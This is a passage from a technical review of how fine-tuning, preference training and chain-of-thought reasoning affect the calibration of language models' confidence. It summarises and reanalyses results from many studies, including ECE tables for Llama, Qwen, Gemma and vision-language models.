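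Bayesian-LoRA took 1.23 times as long to train as plain LoRA. Prediction took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four. Bayesian-LoRA also improved calibration in larger, instruction-tuned models that solved competition mathematics with a chain of thought. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the ECE from 0.122 to 0.058 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.090 to 0.063 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, with slightly higher accuracy for both.

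### Dataset size, training length and starting model

Most of these experiments compare a remedy only with plain LoRA, but Wang and colleagues also tested the model before fine-tuning. On CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-13B with three examples in the prompt was well calibrated but often wrong. Fine-tuning it with a single LoRA adapter made it more accurate but overconfident in its mistakes, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' results for small datasets.

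Miscalibration can be small with more data. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, using datasets of about 6,000 to 14,000 examples. ECE was fairly low with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA's probabilities clustered more at the extremes. They measured confidence from an added classification layer, not from answer tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that a Mistral 7B model was well calibrated after SFT on broad instruction data, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT lowered ECE (see the section on reinforcement learning).

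The broadest test is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which fine-tuned six models on translation into Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and the mathematics problems of GSM8K. It compared twelve confidence measures before and after SFT, using the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much discarding the least confident outputs raises the average quality of the rest, so it measures discrimination, not calibration. It got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and better in 104.

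The even split may also be misleading. Some of the twelve measures, such as the average token probability, rise with a model's confidence, while uncertainty measures, such as the average token entropy, fall. The reported changes for these two are nearly equal and opposite, for example +0.626 and −0.638 on SQuAD for BART, a small older model. This suggests that the paper did not reverse the sign of the uncertainty measures, in which case many of the apparent deteriorations are improvements and vice versa. The average token probability ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five exceptions were on GSM8K.

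The same experiments support the logit-growth argument more directly. Average log-probabilities drifted upwards with each epoch, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD questions, confidence rose from one epoch to the next without an improvement in quality for 44.9% of answers, and rose with an improvement for only 8.3%. The starting model also mattered. With the instruction-tuned Flan-T5, 80% of translations improved while confidence in them fell between the first epoch and the end of training.

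Training length explains part of the effect of dataset size, since more examples mean more steps at a fixed number of epochs. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 2,000 significantly changed the score in 31 of the 216 combinations, but in only 13 when every model trained for 2,500 steps.

### Questions unlike the training data

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on OpenBookQA for 5,000 steps, then tested it on four subject areas from MMLU: computer science, engineering, law and health. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% on OpenBookQA to between 37% and 48%, but its confidence did not fall nearly as far, and the ECE rose from 0.161 to between 0.34 and 0.38. With Laplace-LoRA, the ECE was between 0.16 and 0.26. These results do not include the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the calibration error fine-tuning caused.

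Lin and colleagues compared the remedies on the same four areas, again after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. Bayesian-LoRA had a lower average ECE (0.152) than Laplace-LoRA (0.172) or a fitted temperature (0.182). On OpenBookQA itself, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.035, compared with 0.057 for Bayesian-LoRA and 0.072 for the fitted temperature. C-LoRA had an ECE of 0.040 on OpenBookQA, but 0.125 on chemistry questions and 0.182 on physics questions. Plain LoRA had an ECE of 0.297 on chemistry and 0.362 on physics.

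## Instruction tuning, preference training and the chat format

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU. Before post-training, the points lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the ECE was 0.074. OpenAI scored all four options, which roughly halves the ECE of an overconfident model.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this disclosure an exception that later releases did not follow. It compares calibration only before and after post-training, so it does not show which step harmed calibration. Later work on open models has tried to identify that step.

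### Six open models before and after tuning

A base model receives plain text, while an assistant normally receives its prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. If each model is tested in its usual format, both the weights and the prompt differ. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these effects by testing each tuned model twice on MMLU, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the template, where the assistant's turn already began with "Answer:". Both times, they read the probabilities of the letters A to D.

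| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, template | Last ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 82% |
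| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 96% |

ECE rose in all six models, although accuracy rose too, so confidence grew by more than accuracy did.

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE with the plain prompt, and the template added another 0.027, or 17% of the total increase. The template's share differed widely between families. It accounted for about half of the increase in the two Llama models, whose total increase was small, but only 1% in Qwen3 4B.

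The last column shows how close each model came to being certain of every answer, assuming these are top-answer scores, as their size suggests. The Gemma models were almost always certain. A few underconfident answers could explain the figure above 100%. The Llama models were only about halfway to that level of certainty, and the larger one was no better by this measure. Its lower ECE mostly reflects its higher accuracy.

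### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They paired each question with each of its four answer options in turn. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage stated by the model, and a phrase it chose from seven ranging from "very low" to "very high".

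Putting the answer in the assistant's turn instead of the user's raised average confidence by 15.8 percentage points with the first method, 18.1 with the second and 26.8 with the third. It raised ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

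The effect was in the same direction on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, whose ECE was 0.077 to 0.113 higher for answers in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an ownership bias and point out that sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

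However, for the two kinds of stated confidence, the comparison changes the wording of the question as well as the position of the answer. The question was about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the difference. The bias also cannot directly explain why the template makes letter probabilities more extreme, because the model assigns them before the prompt contains an answer. The bias matters mainly when someone asks a model to check a finished answer. Placing that answer in the user's message lowered the average ECE of the "true" probabilities on MMLU from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway back to the base models' 0.096.

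### Why maximising reward sharpens probabilities

The RLHF reward gives a more general reason for overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of two-choice questions, and the first answer is right on 60% of them. The original model is calibrated, so it gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, training on reward alone would push the model towards always giving the first answer.

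RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the trained model gives the first answer the probability $q$, training maximises

$$J(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{0.6} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.4}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original probabilities. It is 0 at $q = 0.6$ and grows as $q$ moves away, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the slope of $J$ to zero gives

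$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

The reward therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the better answer. The same calculation for any number of answers gives the general rule

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its average reward and $\pi^*(y)$ is its probability at the optimum. For the two answers in the example:

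| Penalty strength β | Confidence in the first answer | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.60 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 60% | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.39 |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the trained model's confidence in the first answer approaches 1, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time. The original model was calibrated, so training with any finite penalty makes the model overconfident.

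The training does, however, preserve the order of the confidences. At $\beta = 0.1$, a group of questions with an original confidence and accuracy of 0.7 ends up with a confidence of 0.992, and a group at 0.9 ends up with 0.99996. Confidence is still higher where accuracy is higher, so in this idealised case the training worsens calibration but does not change AUROC.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, describe the same effect one update at a time. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens that lead to better-than-average rewards. A token with even a slight advantage becomes more probable at every update, so its probability can come close to 1 after many updates.

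The derivation gives the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Training may stop well before the optimum, and a reward model scores tone, length and helpfulness as well as correctness. People mostly judge full replies rather than single answer letters, so the sharpening has to carry over from ordinary conversation to multiple-choice questions.

### Preference pairs and preference collapse

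DPO uses a log loss, but as Xie and colleagues point out, this loss applies to the probability that people prefer one reply to another, not to the probability of the reply itself. DPO computes the first from the second:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first of two replies, and that the original model gives the two replies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is lowest when the formula gives 0.6, so the bracket must equal $\ln(0.6/0.4)/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 4.05, so training multiplies the original odds of 1.5 by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, which raises the probability of the first reply to 0.989. The formula can therefore predict people's preferences with perfect calibration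 while the model's own probabilities for the replies are far too extreme.

With real data the result can be worse. If each pair of replies appears with a single judgment, one reply always wins, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two grows. Logits grow in a similar way during fine-tuning on small datasets.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term preference collapse to mean that a model favours the preferred reply more strongly than people do. They propose that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. On questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a set of medical exams, they measured an ECE of 0.142 for Vicuna 7B, 0.156 for OLMo 2 7B, 0.195 for a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tulu and 0.201 for a Mistral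 7B model. Further SFT on 3,000 such questions lowered the four ECEs to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues picked models with notably poor calibration, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. These ECEs are therefore not typical of assistants in general.

Their explanation, preference collapse, can hardly account for Vicuna's overconfidence either. They describe Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers trained it only with SFT, without preference training. Another of their measurements is consistent with this. Given pairs of replies from a preference dataset, Vicuna assigned the preferred reply a higher probability in only 23% of cases, compared with 71% to 75% for the three DPO models. Vicuna was, however, the least overconfident of the four relative to its errors. Its ECE was 25% of its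 error rate, compared with 41% to 55% for the DPO models.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

A reward model can also make a language model overconfident by rewarding replies for sounding confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a dataset of reply pairs in which one reply is better. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the replies, with random scores from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

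When two copies of the same reply differed only in that line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply a high one, the reward models ranked the worse reply higher far more often than they did without the scores. A DPO model used as a reward model had the same bias.

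Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Two SFT models gave a wide range of scores, while the versions trained further, one with RLHF and one with DPO, mostly gave scores near 10. Across six datasets, RLHF generally raised accuracy but made ECE and AUROC worse.

They tried two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model on replies with high and low scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence after a good reply and low confidence after a bad one. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

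$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence line, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 1 point below average loses another 0.8 points if its stated confidence is 0.9 and gains 0.8 if it is 0.1, so training rewards low confidence in poor answers.

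This evidence concerns confidence stated in words. A bare letter such as "B" has no confident or hesitant wording for a reward model to score differently. Reward models' bias toward confident wording is a well-supported cause of overconfident statements, but it is only indirect evidence about answer-token probabilities.

### Instruction data and label smoothing

Overconfidence can appear before preference training starts. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a broad instruction dataset and found that SFT alone made calibration on MMLU significantly worse.

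They start from the difference between instruction data and exam questions, which means that a model trained on one has to generalise to the other. A theorem from earlier work puts a tighter limit on the model's error on the other when its internal features are more independent of one another, but fine-tuning tends to make features less diverse. The argument is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes that a model's output is a sum of functions of single features, which is not true of language models.

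Huang and colleagues propose label smoothing, with the probability taken from the correct token spread over the whole vocabulary. With smoothing rate $\varepsilon$ and $K$ tokens, the targets are

$$t_y = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \;\text{ for every other token } k$$

In their tests, this lowered calibration error after SFT with almost no effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for Llama 3 8B but much smaller for the 3B and 1B versions. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller models' combination of a small hidden layer and a large vocabulary, which limits how concentrated their predictions can become and so leaves less overconfidence to remove.

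The smoothed targets have little direct effect on confidences renormalised over the answer letters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the target is about 0.9 for the correct letter and 0.0000008 for each wrong one. A model that matched these targets would have a raw confidence of about 0.9, but a confidence above 0.99999 after renormalising over A to D. Any improvement in the renormalised figure would have to come from an indirect effect of the smoothing, such as more diverse features.

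### Weighing supervised fine-tuning against preference training

The most controlled comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained the assistant model Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data. The data covered the seven test tasks, which included multiple choice, trivia and grade-school mathematics. They measured confidence using the label probabilities for classification and, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

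SFT lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO made the confidences less reliable. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from the training methods. Similarly, among the Mistral 7B models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the SFT version stayed better calibrated than the one that also went through DPO.

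But SFT had favourable conditions in this experiment. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of question as in the test, where the log loss directly rewards calibration. For the open questions, they trained on the model's own correct solutions to preserve its existing skills. Training on the original GSM8K solutions instead lowered accuracy on that task from 92.5% to 83.1%, while the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

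Broad instruction tuning differs in that it trains models mostly on conversations, and they are then tested on exams. Huang and colleagues' results and Vicuna both show overconfidence after SFT alone. Xiao and colleagues found that too much SFT on exam questions can also harm calibration. When they also trained their models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy reached about 90%, but calibration was poor unless they added a separate penalty for calibration error.

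SFT and preference training therefore cause overconfidence for different reasons. After SFT, it comes from overfitting or from test questions unlike the training data, and more data, fewer passes or more relevant examples can reduce it. Preference training can leave a model overconfident even with unlimited data and test questions just like those in training, because its optimum is not calibrated. Preference training is therefore the more consistent cause, although SFT alone produces overconfidence in some models.

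It is harder to say how much each step contributes to a particular assistant's miscalibration. Developers combine the steps in different amounts, and some assistants are fairly well calibrated. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, before any further training, GLM-4 9B had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.086 on four classification tasks, while two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models had ECEs between 0.100 and 0.357. The six-model comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the steps either, because it includes only base models and finished assistants.

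### Tuning can improve entropy calibration

By one other measure, instruction tuning often brings models closer to calibration. This is the measure that Cao and colleagues used for long texts, which compares two averages over tokens:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}\bigl[-\ln p(\text{token})\bigr], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\bigl[-\ln p(\text{token})\bigr]$$

A model is entropy calibrated if $H = L$. If $H$ is larger, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent. If $H$ is smaller, the model is overconfident and its text tends to become repetitive. Base models have too much entropy in long texts.

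Cao and colleagues gave models 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article, a story or a programming solution and had them continue it. In the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families, instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text, which brought the two closer together. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 3.0 nats per token and a loss of 2.5. If tuning changes both to 2.7, the calibration error, which is the gap between them, falls from 0.5 to 0, even though the model predicts human text less well. Sampling at a temperature below 1 involves the same trade-off. In the largest tuned models, entropy fell below the loss.

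Llama 3 was an exception, with a larger error after tuning. Cao and colleagues suspect that its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was misconfigured, so the exception may not be real.

The improvement is consistent with the higher ECEs on MMLU, because tuning concentrates the probabilities in both cases. A base model is too uncertain when it writes a long story, so concentration can help up to a point. But its letter probabilities on multiple-choice questions are already close to calibrated, and concentrating them makes them overconfident.

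## What a chain of thought does to the answer's probability

Most measurements so far come from models that answer immediately. When a model reasons first, the probability of its answer token is conditional on the reasoning. The reasoning usually ends by naming the answer, so the token is easy to predict even if the reasoning is wrong.

### A probability given one line of reasoning

Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The total probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

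$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The answer token's probability in a single reply is only the last factor, for the one $r$ that the model happened to write.

Suppose a model reasons ten times about a two-choice question. Six chains end in A and four in B, each with a probability of 0.99 on the answer token. Averaged over the chains, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Suppose also that A is right on 60% of such questions and B on the rest. A single sampled answer is then right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, at a confidence of 0.99. The majority answer, A, is right 60% of the time and gets 60% of the votes, so the vote share is calibrated.

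Suppose the same model answered directly, with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A sampled answer would still be right 52% of the time, but its confidence would be 0.6 or 0.4, which matches how often each answer is right. In this example, reasoning moves nearly all the uncertainty about the answer from the answer token to the choice of chain, without removing any. The entropy over the two answers is 0.674 nats before the model reasons and 0.056 nats after it has written a chain.

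A probability of 0.99 for B may be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the next token, because text that concludes "so it must be B" nearly always continues with B. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a "yes" whose extremely high probability is fully justified by the words before it. The 0.99 is miscalibrated only as an estimate of the probability that B is correct.

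*CALIBER* (2026) separates two reasonable forecasts of correctness. Confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, while confidence after reasoning estimates how likely the answer it reached is to be right. In the example, the answer token's probability matches neither forecast. The first should be 0.52, and the second should be 0.6 for a chain that ends in A and 0.4 for one that ends in B, unless the chain contains some further clue.

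Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that an answer should be chosen because many plausible lines of reasoning support it, since a single reply may be probable because of its wording. Sampling several chains and counting their answers estimates that support. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which proposed this kind of voting, reported higher accuracy and better calibration, with most of the accuracy gain coming from the first 5 or 10 chains. Vote shares can still be miscalibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident for base models on GSM8K.

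The same argument explains how reasoning can damage the ranking of answers as well as the level of confidence. We can extend the example with an equal number of easier questions, on which nine of ten chains agree and the majority is right 90% of the time. If every answer token still has a probability of 0.99, the token probabilities have an AUROC of 0.5. The vote shares, 0.9 for the easier questions and 0.6 for the others, have an AUROC of 0.70.

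### Vision-language models on four datasets

The most detailed test of this effect used models that take images as well as text. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared four instruction-tuned models (Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL) with and without a prompt to think step by step. It also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained to reason without being asked.

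Two of the datasets, MathVista (mathematics with figures) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level exam questions shown as images), require several steps of reasoning. OK-VQA consists of questions about photographs, and answering them requires outside knowledge. The Oxford Pet dataset, where the task is to name an animal's breed, served as a control because reasoning should help little on this task.

Welch and colleagues used the product of the answer tokens' probabilities as the confidence, excluding the reasoning tokens. For comparison, they also sampled ten replies and measured how well they agreed. Their main measure was the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell lists direct answers, prompted reasoning and the Thinking model, in that order. The accuracies are for single replies.

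| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Rejection ratio, answer probability | Rejection ratio, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pet | 79.3 / 76.2 / 77.2 | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1 / 46.0 / 56.6 | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| MathVista | 63.6 / 70.4 / 80.3 | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

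Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for the answer probability in all 16 combinations of instruction-tuned model and dataset. On MathVista, the Thinking model's answer probabilities were nearly useless for ranking, although its accuracy was the highest in the table. The loss was much smaller on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness also fell almost everywhere, with one small rise for Gemma on MMMU-Pro, where it was close to zero with and without the reasoning.

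Agreement ranked answers better with reasoning than without in 12 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were all four models on the Pet dataset, where reasoning made the ranking worse. This fits the formula, since reasoning can move uncertainty into the choice of chain only if different chains lead to different breeds, and a model that misidentifies a dog may do so in every chain.

Part of the drop for answer probabilities may come from sampling the answers, mostly at a temperature of 1. A direct reply sometimes contained an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. Such answers are usually wrong, which makes direct replies easy to rank. When the model reasons first, the random choice happens earlier, and the final token's probability no longer reflects it.

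A user who wants fewer mistakes may still be better off with reasoning. Welch and colleagues also measured how often a model's answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all confidence thresholds. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, prompted reasoning lowered this rate from 0.143 to 0.126. The confidences ranked answers less well, but the model gave fewer wrong answers.

### Calibration error and its three exceptions

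ECE for the answer probability rose with reasoning in 13 of the 16 combinations. The first three rows below are typical, and the last three are the exceptions. The final column again shows how close each model came to assigning 100% probability to every answer it gave.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 9B, MathVista | 63.7 → 62.6 | 0.047 → 0.200 | 13% → 53% |
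| InternVL3 9B, MMMU-Pro | 28.9 → 29.8 | 0.168 → 0.468 | 24% → 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MathVista | 70.9 → 80.8 | 0.174 → 0.182 | 60% → 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Oxford Pet | 82.2 → 86.4 | 0.150 → 0.136 | 84% → 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 42.9 → 56.7 | 0.431 → 0.410 | 75% → 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Oxford Pet | 65.2 → 70.4 | 0.301 → 0.161 | 86% → 54% |

InternVL3's accuracy hardly changed, so the rise in its ECE comes from a change in its confidence. In Qwen3-VL-32B's two exceptions, only accuracy improved. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B's ECE on the Pet dataset equals its error rate, as it would if the model assigned a probability of 1 to every breed it named.

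Gemma on the Pet dataset is a real exception. Its accuracy rose by 5 points, too little to explain the 0.14 drop in ECE. If it was overconfident at every confidence level both times, its average confidence fell from about 0.95 to 0.87, the opposite of the usual effect. Yet its rejection ratio also fell, from 0.498 to 0.200, so its confidences became better calibrated on average but less useful for identifying wrong answers.

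Agreement had a lower ECE with reasoning than without it in all 16 combinations. Of the measures that Welch and colleagues compared, the answer probability was usually the best calibrated without reasoning, while agreement was usually the best calibrated with it.

### Masking the answer inside the reasoning

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning, meaning that the reasoning commits the model to an answer before it generates the answer token. To test this, they masked every mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's finished chains of thought on OK-VQA and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The answers did not change, so accuracy could not affect the result. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

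| Rejection ratio | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| With reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered 94% of the lost ranking quality, which is strong evidence that the written answer itself caused the loss on these short factual questions. On MathVista, masking recovered only 21%. If a chain contains "12 + 5 =" and then a mask, the answer is still obvious, so masking the number cannot undo the conditioning. The random masks also made the ranking worse on MathVista, which suggests that gaps in a calculation disturb the probabilities in other ways. Welch and colleagues ran the comparison on one model and only on questions where the chain mentioned the final answer.

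The paper's other tests support the same conclusion. The more often a chain mentioned the final answer, the higher the answer's probability, even among wrong answers. On MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer, measured at successive points in the chain, rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. In a test on 200 questions, the model reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation, and the answer's probability came close to 1 after one earlier round.

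Across questions, longer chains went with lower confidence, so length alone cannot explain the overconfidence. Confidence in the eventual answer still grows within a single chain. The two findings are compatible because hard questions lead to long chains and leave the model less certain at the end.

Reasoning worsens the ranking of answers by confidence because it raises confidence by amounts that vary from chain to chain for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the chain repeats its conclusion. The same increase in log-odds for every answer, right or wrong, would preserve the ranking. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds of every answer would raise a confidence of 0.60 to 0.92 and one of 0.95 to 0.993.

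### Text-only models on MMLU

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, made the direct comparison that Zhang and colleagues' tests with worked explanations lacked. They gave seven instruction-tuned models all the MMLU questions twice, asking once for only a letter and once for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. Each prompt contained the same solved example, with or without its reasoning. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

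| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same answer both times | Brier score divided by ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 2.4 → 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 2.6 → 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 2.2 → 2.1 |
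| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 2.2 → 2.0 |

ECE rose in five of the seven models and fell in the two from OpenAI. The second column is the better test because it covers only the questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so its accuracy was identical and only its confidence could change. ECE rose in all seven models on those questions.

The last column suggests why the OpenAI models improved overall. The Brier scores in this study are too large for the two-outcome version and appear to add up the squared errors for all the answer options. Under that version, a model that is certain of every answer scores 2 for each mistake, so its Brier score is exactly twice its ECE. A ratio near 2 therefore indicates near-certainty, and all seven models had ratios near 2 with reasoning. The two GPT-4o models were already near 2 when they answered directly, so their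 confidence could rise only slightly, and their higher accuracy lowered the ECE.

Confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning is especially harmful when the model is mistaken, but some of the difference is a ceiling effect. Right answers start closer to 1 and have less room to rise, as in the log-odds example above. Their paper reports no AUROC or similar measure, so it shows that reasoning harms the level of confidence, but not whether it affects how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

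In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It described all four as symptoms but still picked the right answer, and its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. This suggests that the mere presence of reasoning can make a model more certain, even when the reasoning doesn't reach a conclusion. However, this is a single case, and the paper's models are from 2024 and did not have the long reasoning training of current assistants.

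### A pre-registered analysis, and confidence at each step

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered the conditioning problem during their study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had committed in advance to comparing token probabilities with the confidence that models state as a number. Their prompts asked for reasoning first, and they noticed that the reasoning often named the answer, which strongly biased the token that followed. They published the planned comparison with a warning about this bias.

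For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, the token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidences and usually had a somewhat higher ECE. The conditioning argument predicts this. But every model reasoned before every answer, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the reasoning caused.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, split Qwen2.5 7B's solutions to 300 GSM8K problems into steps and computed a confidence for each step from the average logprob of its tokens. The ECE of these confidences, measured against whether the final answer was right, was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao presents this as calibration worsening as the reasoning goes on.

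The rise in ECE at later steps probably has more to do with which problems need long solutions than with the model's confidence. The formula that turns logprobs into confidences adds 1.5 and applies a sigmoid, so even a step whose tokens all have probability 1 gets only 0.818. At the first step, all 300 confidences lay between 0.802 and 0.818. With confidence nearly fixed at 0.81 and an accuracy of 63%, the ECE must be about 0.18. An ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step then implies that about 50% of the solutions that got that far were right. The average solution had about five steps, so those with eight were probably answers to harder problems. The statistical evidence for the rise is also weak. The paper calls it steady but reports a rank correlation of 0.27 between step and ECE (p = 0.45), whereas a steady rise would give 1.

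In his other, more informative experiment, Zhao sampled five completions after each step and computed the entropy of their final answers. The total drop in entropy over a solution did not predict whether the answer was right, and was slightly larger for wrong answers (0.68 nats, against 0.59 for right ones). Reasoning made the model more certain whether or not its answer was right, much as in the vision-language models.

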